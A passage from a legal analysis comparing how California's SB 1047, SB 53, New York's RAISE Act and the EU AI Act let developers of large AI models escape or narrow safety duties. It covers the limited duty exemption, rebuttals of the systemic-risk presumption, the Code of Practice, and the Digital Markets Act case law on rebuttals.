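If Alder did not qualify in advance, the company could train it under the full duties and try again afterwards. The company then had to test whether the exemption applied, following the safety and security protocol it had written before training.

That protocol had to name specific tests and the results that would provide reasonable assurance. It also had to explain how the testing accounted for the safety margin, fine-tuning by outside experts, other later modifications, and the possibility of someone using the model to create another dangerous one. The description had to be detailed enough for third parties to replicate the procedure.

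Requiring the company to decide what would count as a pass before it saw Alder's results was one of the better parts of the design. The Frontier Model Division would have had a copy of the protocol, so the company would have found it awkward to lower the standard later. But the company set the standard itself, which was a weakness. The Division could publish guidance on what protocols should contain, but the company did not need the Division's approval.

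An exemption after training would also have saved less money, because Alder's developer would already have paid for security measures, a shutdown capability and the protocol. The developer would have saved mainly on the safeguards required for release and the cost of maintaining all these measures.

The bill was weaker on models that became exempt before training, because the duty to test applied only to models without an exemption. If the company had forecast that Alder would be unremarkable, no provision would have expressly required it to test that forecast.

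### Certification

A developer that exempted its model before training had to certify the basis for its decision to the Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. A certification after training also had to include the testing method and results. Under the June text, the developer had to send this second certification whether or not the exemption applied.

The second certification was due "within 90 days and no more than 30 days after" the start of commercial, public or widespread use. The wording is awkward, but the most natural reading is that the 90 days ran from the determination and the earlier deadline applied. If the company exempted Alder on 15 June 2026 and released it on 1 July, it would have had until 31 July to certify, so the public could have been using the model for a month before the state received the evidence that it was harmless.

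The Division could not reject a certification. It had to review certifications every year, publish a summary of its findings and advise the Attorney General about possible violations. Unlike an EU provider, a developer therefore did not have to wait for an answer, but it also never received a decision it could rely on if someone later questioned the exemption.

The threat of perjury would have deterred lying more than carelessness. In California, perjury requires a person to wilfully state something they know to be false. An executive who signed a certificate they believed, even one based on poor tests, would not have committed the crime. The bill relied on civil liability to deal with careless developers.

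### What happened if the developer was wrong

The February bill had no protection for honest mistakes. In March, legislators added a clause for developers that made a "good faith error" about the exemption before training. The clause treated such a developer as having complied with the rules for that determination if it did two things:

- reported the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of completing training
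- stopped operating the model until it complied with the duties it had avoided

Suppose the company exempts Alder before training and finishes training it on 1 June 2026. On 20 June, its researchers discover that the model gives substantial help with designing a pathogen. The company has until 1 July to report the error, and it can shut Alder down and put the missing protections in place. If the researchers discover this on 16 July instead, the company has missed the deadline, even if it reports the error within the hour, because the 30 days run from the end of training. The deadline gave companies a good reason to test their models promptly, which partly made up for the lack of a duty to test.

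A developer outside the good-faith clause was not automatically liable, but an "unreasonable" exemption did not relieve it of any duties. An exemption was unreasonable if the developer reached the wrong conclusion because it had not taken into account reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its testing.

The bill defined foreseeability in an unusual way. A risk or a weakness in testing was reasonably foreseeable if one of the following had already identified it by the time the developer released the model:

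- another developer of a comparable or comparably powerful model
- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is the federal standards agency, or the Frontier Model Division
- an independent standard-setting or testing organisation cited by NIST or the Division

This was stricter than it looks because the relevant date was the model's release. The company could have made a sensible decision about Alder in January and still have had an unreasonable exemption in July if somebody had discovered a new risk in the meantime. The text also didn't require the other developer to have published its discovery, so, read literally, a competitor's confidential test result could have made a risk foreseeable to a company that had no way of knowing about it. A court might well have read the provision more narrowly, because the underlying question was whether the company claiming the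 exemption had been reasonable.

The definition was also too lenient because a risk that was new to the whole industry was arguably not foreseeable, however little testing the developer had done. This favoured the developer of the most advanced model, who is most likely to encounter a danger that nobody has seen before. An exemption for such a model should have been hard to justify anyway, but the rule on unreasonable exemptions would have done little to penalise a mistaken one.

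The Attorney General could sue over violations. Under the June text, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. For Alder, those limits would be $15 million and $45 million. The court could also order the company to delete the model, but only in response to death, bodily harm, theft of or harm to property, or an imminent threat to public safety. The court could not impose civil penalties for violations before 2026.

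### Which duties fell away and which stayed

The exemption lifted both the duties that applied before training, such as cybersecurity and the ability to shut the model down, and those that applied at release. Without an exemption, the bill required a developer to take reasonable steps to stop people from using the model, or versions derived from it, to cause critical harm. The developer also had to make the model's actions traceable as far as reasonably possible and set requirements for other developers who built on the model.

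The exemption also lifted two prohibitions. A developer without an exemption could not train or release a covered model if there remained an unreasonable risk that someone would use its hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. Lifting these prohibitions mattered only if the developer was mistaken and the model did have such capabilities, so the rules about unreasonable exemptions were very important.

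A developer that claimed the exemption still had to report certain incidents, including unauthorised use of the model's hazardous capability, a sensible precaution in case the developer was wrong to determine that the model had none. It also had to re-evaluate the model's capabilities periodically, follow the rules that protected whistleblowers, and publish its prices if it sold access to the model. Cloud companies had to check the identity of any customer that used enough compute to train a covered model, whether or not the customer intended to claim an exemption.

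### Why the Assembly committee removed it

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 with the exemption still in it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection then considered the bill on 18 June, and the next version, dated 20 June, contained no exemption.

The committee's analysis described the exemption as a way for developers to "self-certify" that their models had no harmful capabilities. Its first objection was that developers had to assess a model before it existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and argued that a developer had to train a model in order to test it, but could not train it until it had determined that the model qualified for the exemption. The Chamber said this "perpetual catch-22" prevented companies from training frontier models at all.

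This argument misdescribed the bill, because a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train its model if it met the other duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee had explained this in April, when a coalition of opponents made the same argument about positive safety determinations. The Chamber's later version is almost identical, except that it uses the exemption's new name. By June, the argument was even weaker, because developers no longer had to consider the exemption before training and could still claim it after testing the finished model.

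The remaining objection is that the route before training was of little use. Hardly any developer could have exempted an ambitious model in advance, so in practice most would have had to accept the full duties during training. This was a reason to remove that route, or to keep it for the rare model that qualified, but not a reason to also deny the exemption after training to developers with good test results.

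The committee's other reason applied to both routes. The bill assumed that advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, so the committee thought it made "little sense to fully exempt a subset of these models". This overstated the exemption, because exempt developers kept some duties. More importantly, the conclusion follows only if compute is the source of the danger. If compute is merely a proxy for dangerous capabilities, some models above the threshold will lack them, and it makes sense to treat those models differently.

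In the same analysis, the committee accepted that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless". It responded by letting the Frontier Model Division change the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. The committee preferred to correct the threshold for all models at once rather than let each developer argue about its own model.

That choice is defensible because a regulator can adjust a threshold using evidence from the whole industry, while a developer deciding on its own exemption has an obvious interest in the answer. The Future of Life Institute had made a related point in April, when it asked for outside audits of safety protocols so that large companies would not be "grading their own homework". However, even an adjusted threshold treats all models trained with the same amount of compute alike, so it cannot separate a dangerous model trained with 2 ×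 10^26 operations from another that is not dangerous.

The committee also closed a loophole that might have been easier to use than the limited duty exemption. The June text excused "derivative" models from most duties, and its definition of a derivative included an unmodified copy. The committee noticed that a developer could train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt, without having to show anything about its capabilities. The amendments made developers responsible for copies and modified versions under their control.

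### What replaced the exemption

As amended by the committee, the bill required every developer of a covered model to set up a governance programme before training and assess the model's risks before using or releasing it. The test changed from whether the model had a hazardous capability to whether it posed an "unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm". From 2028, the bill would also have required developers to obtain a certificate from an accredited outside auditor.

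Legislators softened this framework over the summer. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, developers would face civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. The final text, which the Legislature sent to the governor in September, required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and to send the Attorney General statements of compliance. Annual audits would have started in 2026 instead of 2028.

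Suppose Alder had been subject to this final text and thorough tests had shown it to be harmless. The company would still have had to write a protocol, publish a redacted copy and pay for an audit every year. The test results could not have removed the duties altogether, but they might have reduced the work involved, because cybersecurity measures only had to be "appropriate in light of the risks associated with the covered model".

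The final bill still did not cover models that cost too little to train. The regulator could change the threshold for the number of operations but not the $100 million cost condition, so larger and larger training runs would have fallen outside the bill as computing became cheaper, however dangerous the resulting models were. The Assembly committee recognised the problem and left it to future legislation.

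### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a key question in the debate was whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. He objected that smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous than those the bill covered, and that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

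The exemption could not have met the first objection, because it only removed duties from models above the threshold. It would have partly met the second by excusing large models that had no dangerous abilities. But Newsom also wanted the law to consider how people used a system, such as whether they deployed it in a high-risk environment or with sensitive data. The exemption would not have done this, because it depended on what a model could do. A highly capable model that a company used only to summarise meetings would still have faced the full duties.

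Newsom did not mention the exemption, and his veto message gives no reason to think that keeping it would have saved the bill. The message does show that removing it weakened the case for the bill. Until June, supporters could have answered objections to the threshold by saying that developers could get an exemption with evidence about a model's actual capabilities. By September, they could say only that the duties were proportionate and that the state could update the threshold.

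### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California enacted a narrower law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after the veto (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025). The law, formally the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the requirement that the compute cost more than $100 million. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. According to the official digest reproduced by CalMatters, they must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks.

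SB 53 does not exempt a model whose developer shows that it is not dangerous. Such an exemption would be hard to fit into the law, because its main category is the developer, not the model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a company is a frontier developer if it has "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model. A company therefore enters the category as soon as it starts a large enough training run, regardless of what later tests show.

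Evidence that a model is harmless still has some effect. A large developer's framework must explain how the developer decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. If the tests find no such capabilities, the developer may need few mitigations under its own framework, but it must still publish the framework and report on each new model. The law also requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027. Like the Assembly committee's amendments to SB 1047, these updates would correct the threshold for all developers at once.

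New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has no limited duty exemption either. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million. It excluded accredited universities engaged in academic research, but on the basis of who trained the model, not what the model could do. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments based on SB 53, including a revenue test of $500 million. Under both the RAISE Act and SB 53, a small company may therefore avoid the heaviest duties even if its model is dangerous, while a large one cannot avoid them by proving that its model is safe.

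## How can duties be narrowed while a model stays above the threshold?

A provider whose rebuttal fails, or who never attempts one, may still avoid some EU duties under four rules. The provider applies each rule itself and the AI Office can check afterwards, but open-source relief for a model above the threshold first requires a successful rebuttal.

| Route | What the company must show | How the relief ends |
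|---|---|---|
| "Similarly safe or safer" model | That the model is no riskier than a reference model | The reference model loses its status, or the model becomes riskier |
| Modifying someone else's model | That the change is not significant, usually because it used no more than a third of the original training compute | The change proves to be significant |
| Open-source release | A free licence, public weights, no charge and no systemic-risk status | The provider changes the terms, or the model gains systemic-risk status |
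| Release before 2 August 2025 | The date the model entered the EU market | The period expires on 2 August 2027 |

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them and mitigate their risks, but leaves the details open. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies many of those details. Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

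Signatories can do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the AI Office has received its Model Report, which sets out the assessment and the safeguards.
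- The signatory knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

The first condition is less strict than it looks, because a model from early 2025 can serve as a reference even if nobody has assessed it under the Code. The second condition makes it hard to use a competitor's model. The Code presumes that a signatory has sufficient knowledge of a model if the signatory developed it, or has its parameters and everything else needed for a full assessment.

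The signatory then compares the new model with the reference. The signatory must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must all be equal to or lower than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error, although the signatory may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. There must also be no known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards that could foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous. The signatory has to allow a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge.

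Safeguards count in this comparison, although the Commission refuses to count them in a rebuttal. A new model with weaker safeguards than the reference model may fail even if its scores are no higher.

Signatories make the comparison separately for each risk. Every signatory must consider at least four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Suppose the Commission rejected the arguments about Larch, and the company completed the full assessment and released the model in May 2027. That autumn, the company trains another model, Hazel, with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Hazel scores below Larch on biology tests but well above it at finding software flaws. The company could treat Hazel as similarly safe for biological risk, but not for cyberattacks.

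The status reduces four duties:

- Before release, the signatory does not need independent outside evaluators to test the model for the risk in question.
- After release, it does not have to give such evaluators free access to study that risk, including access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- It can skip the six-monthly updates that the Code requires for a company's most capable models, if the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified.
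- It does not have to publish a summary of the Model Report. If all its models qualify, it can also keep back the summary of its general safety framework.

The company must still do most of the internal work, including identifying risks, evaluating the model, maintaining safeguards, reporting serious incidents and sending the AI Office a Model Report. The relief mainly reduces outside scrutiny, which might have revealed that the company had judged the comparison too generously.

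The exemption from six-monthly updates applies only if the model qualifies for "each identified systemic risk", but the exemption from publication has no such phrase. Hazel's developer might therefore claim that qualifying for biological risk alone lets it keep the whole summary private. That argument is weak, because signatories must interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating risks.

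Siméon Campos, speaking in *The EU Code of Practice*, called the provision "a pretty broad ranging clause" and cited it as one reason the Code focuses on frontier models. A company's new flagship will rarely qualify, because the company builds it to outperform the last one, but a smaller or cheaper model in the same family often could.

### Who checks the comparison

The signatory must justify the comparison in its Model Report, showing how each model meets its conditions, and explain why it used no outside evaluators. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time of release. If the Office believes the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send an interim version and deliver the rest up to 15 business days later. The signatory does not need approval before relying on the status.

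The AI Office can investigate a doubtful comparison by demanding documents or running its own evaluations, and can then request corrective measures. But Martino Lena (2026) objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that compliance still depends partly on providers' own criteria, and proposes a public taxonomy to make their choices visible. The objection applies to this provision because the signatory decides which benchmarks are relevant and which increases are minor.

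Evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across providers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI. This matters less when one company runs the same tests on two of its own models, but it makes it harder for the AI Office to hold different companies to the same standard for what counts as a minor increase.

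Small increases in capability could also add up under the Code. A company might treat a slightly stronger model as similarly safe, then use that model as the reference for another slightly stronger one. SB 1047's exemption before training required lower scores at every step, so a chain of comparisons could only lead to weaker models. Whether the Code allows a chain of stronger models depends on what counts as a full assessment. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed one, and the Code describes the steps that similarly safe models skip as part of that process. On a stricter reading, a similarly safe model cannot become a reference until the company completes the skipped steps, which would break the chain.

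If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do everything it skipped. Suppose researchers discover in 2028 that Larch gives far more help with pathogens than its tests showed. Hazel could stay on the market during those six months without outside testing for biological risk, even though the discovery is also a reason to worry about Hazel. The Code partly addresses this by separately requiring the company to update Hazel's Model Report within a reasonable time if the case for Hazel's safety has been materially undermined.

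### The security exemption

Signatories can also avoid all of the Code's cybersecurity measures for a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. This is probably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. But the Code doesn't specify any tests for this comparison or say whether the model must be less capable in every field. A company could dispute whether the exemption covers a model that is weaker than the best downloadable one in general but better at hacking.

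Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, which still requires "an adequate level" of cybersecurity, so a company that relied on a generous reading would take some legal risk.

Companies that have not signed the Code can make similar arguments, but the European Commission expects them to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing those measures with the Code. These companies may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models.

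The European Commission's page for the Code still carried the July 2025 text in August 2026. On 17 July 2026, the AI Office and signatories discussed how to apply the safety chapter, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The Commission says the AI Office must review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign any new version.

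### Modifying someone else's model

The European Commission considers a company that modifies another company's model to be the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

Take a systemic-risk model called Maple, with 200 billion parameters and 25 trillion training tokens. The formula gives

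6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP,

so the limit for a modification is 1 × 10^25. A hospital software company that trains Maple on another 300 billion tokens of medical text uses 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.2 percent of the original. It does not become a provider, even though its version of Maple is far above the EU threshold. If it used 10 trillion tokens instead, the modification would take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40 percent, and the company would become one.

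If the company cannot be expected to know Maple's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit becomes a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. (For an original model without systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^23, the figure the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models.) A modification with 4 trillion tokens would use 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which is only 16 percent of Maple's compute but exceeds the substitute limit. A company can therefore face more duties because Maple's developer did not disclose the model's training compute.

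The Commission chose a relative limit because training on the same additional data takes more compute for a larger model. It also reasoned that the original provider could not foresee how a modification above the limit would change the risks. Presumably, it expects the provider to foresee the effects of smaller modifications. That expectation is doubtful for fine-tuning that removes safeguards, which can take very little compute. Since the one-third limit is only an indicator, the Commission could still treat such fine-tuning as a significant change in systemic risk.

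A company that modifies an ordinary model beyond the limit has to document only its modification and the data it used. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the new provider must meet the full systemic-risk duties unless it rebuts that presumption.

The rule can also leave a model above the threshold with nobody clearly responsible for the extra duties. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24 more. The Commission's counting rules include the compute behind existing weights, so the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. But the first company never trained a model above the threshold, and the second added only 22 percent of the original compute, which is too little to make it a provider under the indicator. To assign the duties to the second company, the Commission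 would have to argue that the change was significant anyway.

Companies cannot use the one-third rule for upgrades of their own models, because an upgraded model counts as the same model. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer is modifying the model. The Commission suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor.

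### Open-source release

Open-source providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for the authorities or information for companies that build on the model. Those outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about either.

None of this relief applies to a model with systemic risk, so an open-source release of Larch would qualify only if the Commission had accepted the company's arguments.

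The provider decides for itself whether it meets the other conditions, but the European Commission interprets them strictly. Anyone must be free to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model, and its weights, architecture and instructions for use must be public. A research-only licence does not qualify, nor does one that requires large customers to negotiate separate terms. The licence may restrict dangerous uses if the restrictions are proportionate and based on objective criteria.

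The provider also may not charge for the model. It can sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if users must buy that support to get access, or if they can reach the model only through the provider's own website, with paid advertisements. A provider that later adopts any of these practices would have to produce the missing documentation, as would one whose successful rebuttal the Commission reversed or whose model the Commission designated under Annex XIII.

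Under the Code, making a systemic-risk model's parameters publicly available for download ends the signatory's duty to protect the model against theft, as does securely deleting them. Before release, the signatory must still judge the risks acceptable, taking into account that users may remove the safeguards.

### Models released before August 2025

Providers of general-purpose models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. They need no permission for the extra time, which depends only on when the model entered the market, however dangerous it is.

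The European Commission says the extra time covers these models throughout their lifecycle. So a provider could apparently release a much improved version in 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline, as long as the new version came from the same pre-training run.

Even after the deadline, providers of these older models do not have to retrain them or make them unlearn data if this is impossible for past actions, or if information about the data is missing or would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve. They must disclose and justify such gaps in their copyright policy and training-data summary.

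The deadline may also help a provider leave the systemic-risk class, because the comparison with the leading models depends on the date of notification. The Act's reference to "the obligations laid down in this Regulation" suggests that the extra time covers notification too. If so, a provider could wait until 2027 and argue that its model from early 2025 has fallen far behind the leading models.

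The European Commission still gave the 2027 date in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus later postponed duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, by 12 to 16 months. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* counts 11 changes to the Act and reports that none rolled back anything already in force. The duties for general-purpose models were already in force.

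## Who has to prove what, and how convincingly?

In the EU, a provider must convince the Commission that its model does not belong in the systemic-risk class, and the model stays in that class if the Commission remains in doubt. Under SB 1047, a developer only had to reach its own conclusion, which a court could later find unreasonable.

| | EU AI Act, Article 52 | SB 1047, text of 5 June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
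| **Who brings the evidence** | The provider, with its notification | The developer, which tested or compared the model itself and then certified the basis for its decision |
| **Who bears the risk of doubt** | The provider | The developer when it made the decision; in a later lawsuit, possibly the Attorney General |
| **Standard** | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments", which according to the guidelines must manifestly call the presumption into question | "Reasonable assurance", with a margin for safety |
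| **Who decides** | The Commission, subject to review by the EU courts | The developer, subject to a lawsuit by the Attorney General |
| **What applies in the meantime** | All four systemic-risk duties, once the model passes the threshold | All duties until the developer claimed the exemption, then only the few that survived it |

### Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive

Suppose the evidence about Larch and Alder, the hypothetical models from the earlier sections, is good but inconclusive. Well-informed experts think it 70 percent likely that Larch falls short of the most advanced models and 70 percent likely that Alder has no hazardous capability.

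Larch would probably stay in the systemic-risk class, and nobody would have to prove that it is dangerous. Its provider has the burden of production, because the Commission expects it to supply the evidence, and almost certainly has the burden of persuasion too.

The Commission would have to establish only that training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which triggers the presumption. The provider's own notification usually establishes this. A dispute could arise if the Commission designated a model that nobody had notified and the provider denied crossing the threshold. The 30 percent margin for compute estimates leaves room for such a dispute when a model is close to the threshold.

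For Alder, the answer depends on the stage. When the developer made its decision, doubt counted against the exemption, because a 30 percent chance of a hazardous capability is hard to reconcile with "reasonable assurance", and even harder once a safety margin is added. (Auditors use the same term for a high but not absolute level of confidence.) But the developer decided alone, so one that interpreted its own test results generously could have claimed the exemption anyway.

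The bill did not settle who had to prove what if the Attorney General then sued. By default in California, each side must prove that the facts essential to its own claim or defence are more likely true than not. The Attorney General would have argued that the exemption was a defence, since courts usually expect whoever relies on an exception to a statute to prove that it applies. The developer would have replied that an exemption failed only if it was "unreasonable", so the Attorney General had to prove that it was. If the developer was right, a judge who could not decide whether Alder's tests had been good enough would have had to let the exemption stand.

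If the authorities do nothing, an EU provider remains subject to the duties, whereas a Californian developer would have remained exempt. California would also have relied largely on the developer's own certification to learn whether there was anything to challenge.

### What the wording of Article 52 requires

Article 52(2) allows a provider to present "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," its model presents no systemic risks. "Substantiated" means the provider must support its arguments with evidence, but "sufficiently" does not specify how much. "Demonstrate" is a stricter requirement, because the provider must do more than raise a serious question about its model's status.

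"Exceptionally" is ambiguous. It could describe how convincing the arguments must be, or it could record lawmakers' expectation that few models above the threshold would be free of systemic risk. The European Commission seems to read it the second way, since its guidelines explain the provision by noting that such models "typically present systemic risks" but may not always do so. On that reading, the word has no bearing on the standard of proof, and the expectation could turn out to be wrong. Once dozens of models have passed 10^25 FLOP, most of them may be well behind the most capable models, and it would be strange to reject a provider's evidence because too many other providers could produce the same.

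Article 52(3) raises a further puzzle. Under the text on the European Commission's website, the Commission must reject a provider's arguments when they are not sufficiently substantiated "and" the provider was not able to demonstrate that the model presents no systemic risks. Larch's provider might meet just one of these conditions, for example by filing a careful, well-documented case that leaves the Commission only 70 percent convinced.

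A literal reading of Article 52(3) would not then oblige the Commission to reject the arguments, because only one of the two failures has occurred. The provider would have little more than a burden of production, and thorough but inconclusive evidence might be enough. The more natural reading is that arguments are "sufficiently" substantiated only if they demonstrate the point, so the two conditions describe the same failure. The Act provides no separate outcome for a provider that meets one condition but not the other, which suggests that lawmakers intended a single test. Still, the literal reading is probably the best textual argument for a provider in Larch's position.

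In its guidelines, the Commission says it will assess whether a provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption of high-impact capabilities, although the word "manifestly" does not appear in Article 52. The Commission applies this test only to providers that dispute the presumption. Under the guidelines, a provider that concedes high-impact capabilities but denies systemic risk cannot base its arguments on mitigations. Otherwise, the standard for such a provider is the one in the text of the Act.

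### The source of "manifestly"

The phrase comes from Article 3(5) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU regulation of 2022 that is meant to keep markets dominated by large online platforms open and fair. The DMA imposes special obligations on companies that the Commission designates as "gatekeepers". A gatekeeper must meet three requirements, and the DMA presumes each of them from figures:

- The company has a significant impact on the EU market. The DMA presumes this if it had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and offers the same service in at least three member states.
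- Its service is an important gateway through which businesses reach customers. The DMA presumes this from 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- Its position is entrenched and durable, or soon will be. The DMA presumes this if the service reached those user numbers in each of the last three financial years.

Article 3(5) of the DMA, like Article 52(2) of the AI Act, allows a company to present, with its notification, sufficiently substantiated arguments that it exceptionally falls outside the category despite meeting the thresholds. Unlike the AI Act, the DMA specifies that the Commission may reject arguments as insufficiently substantiated "because they do not manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If they do, the Commission may open a market investigation, which it aims to finish within five months. The "manifestly" test therefore helps the Commission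 separate weak cases from those that deserve a longer look.

The Commission's guidelines on the AI Act also borrow from recital 23 of the DMA. In a sentence that follows the recital almost word for word, they place on the provider "the burden of adducing evidence" that the presumption should not apply. They keep the recital's plural "quantitative thresholds", although Article 51 has only one threshold. Under the recital, the Commission should consider how far a platform's user numbers exceed the thresholds, and the guidelines take the same approach to a model's training compute.

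The AI Act is dated 13 June 2024, about a month before the General Court first interpreted "manifestly" in the DMA on 17 July. The lawmakers who wrote Article 52 had the DMA's text available, but they could not have known how strictly the court would read that word. The Commission knew the court's reading when it published its guidelines a year later.

### How rebuttals fared under the DMA

| Outcome | Services | Date |
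|---|---|---|
| Accepted at once | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung Internet Browser | September 2023 |
| | X Ads, TikTok Ads | May 2024 |
| | Apple Ads, Apple Maps | February 2026 |
| Accepted after a market investigation | iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | February 2024 |
| | X | October 2024 |
| Rejected without an investigation | TikTok, Messenger, Facebook Marketplace | September 2023 |

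On this count, the Commission has accepted twelve rebuttals, seven at once and five after an investigation, and has rejected at least three. Every service whose rebuttal reached a market investigation escaped designation, a pattern that Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small* also points out. (Apple's iPadOS had an investigation too, and the Commission designated it in April 2024. But it had not met the user thresholds, so there was no presumption to rebut.)

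A success rate of about four in five is surprising when rebuttals are supposed to succeed only in exceptional cases. The rate is high partly because companies choose which services to contest. Google, for example, did not contest the presumption for its search engine. Companies also talk to the Commission before they notify, so they can drop hopeless arguments early. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had four such meetings. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how a typical service above the thresholds would fare, and even weaker evidence of how a typical AI model would.

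The accepted cases show what kind of argument can work. Apple notified the Commission about Apple Ads and Apple Maps on 27 November 2025 and argued that neither was an important gateway. The Commission agreed ten weeks later (European Commission, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated*, 2026).

The Commission took longer to decide not to designate Microsoft for its Edge browser, and Opera Norway, which makes a rival browser, asked the General Court to annul that decision. The court dismissed the case on 2 September 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Markets Act* (2026). It held that the Commission could rely on Edge's low usage, compare it with that of other browsers, and take into account that Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine that leaves Microsoft with less independent control over the product. Opera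 had stressed that Microsoft preinstalls Edge on Windows computers, but the court accepted the Commission's view that this was not enough to make Edge an important gateway.

The Edge decision supports the argument that a service can pass a threshold in absolute terms and still be minor compared with the leaders. A provider like Larch's would want to argue the same about a model that has passed 10^25 FLOP but trails the leading models on every important benchmark. Relative position matters even more under the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities.

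Most of the services whose rebuttals were rejected had a weaker case. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold, and Messenger was also far above it. But the Commission accepted the rebuttal for Gmail, one of the most widely used email services in the world, so size did not decide every case.

In September 2023, the Commission rejected Meta's rebuttals for Messenger and for Marketplace, Facebook's classified advertising service. According to the General Court (2026) in *Meta v Commission*, the Commission repealed Marketplace's designation on 23 April 2025 because, after Meta changed the service, it no longer met the threshold of 10,000 business users. The court still examined the original designation, since a repeal takes effect only for the future. On 3 June 2026, it upheld the designation of Messenger but annulled that of Marketplace. One reason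 for the annulment, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *General Court partially annuls Meta’s designation as a gatekeeper under the DMA*, was that changes to the platform in 2023 had made the Commission's way of identifying business users inadequate.

### *ByteDance v Commission*

ByteDance brought the first case on these presumptions to reach judgment. It notified the Commission on 3 July 2023 and argued that TikTok should not make it a gatekeeper even if the service met the thresholds. The Commission sent its preliminary views on 26 July, and ByteDance replied a week later. On 5 September the Commission rejected ByteDance's arguments without opening a market investigation. The General Court (2024) dismissed the company's challenge on 17 July 2024.

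ByteDance complained that the Commission had dismissed "qualitative" arguments, meaning those not expressed in figures. The court held that a company may use arguments of any form, as long as they relate directly to one or more of the presumptions. Part of its reasoning concerned recital 23, which lists the elements that the Commission should consider. For the presumption of an entrenched position, the only element listed is how many years the service has met the thresholds. That number also triggers the presumption, so a company could never rebut it if the list were complete. The DMA calls for a rebuttable presumption, so the court concluded that the list could not be complete.

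The court stated briefly that the company bears the burden of proof and must supply the evidence. Verfassungsblog (2024) described this as a reversal of the burden of proof that, together with the high bar for evidence, limits the company's rights of defence.

ByteDance argued that it should be enough to raise "doubts" or to produce prima facie evidence, meaning evidence that would support its case if nobody answered it. It reasoned that success at this stage would only lead to an investigation. The court disagreed. It concluded from the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" that the standard is high, and that a company's case against the presumptions must have "a high degree of plausibility". But the company does not have to rebut a presumption "once and for all". The Commission had referred once to "convincing" evidence, and the court accepted this only because nothing suggested that the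 Commission had meant final proof.

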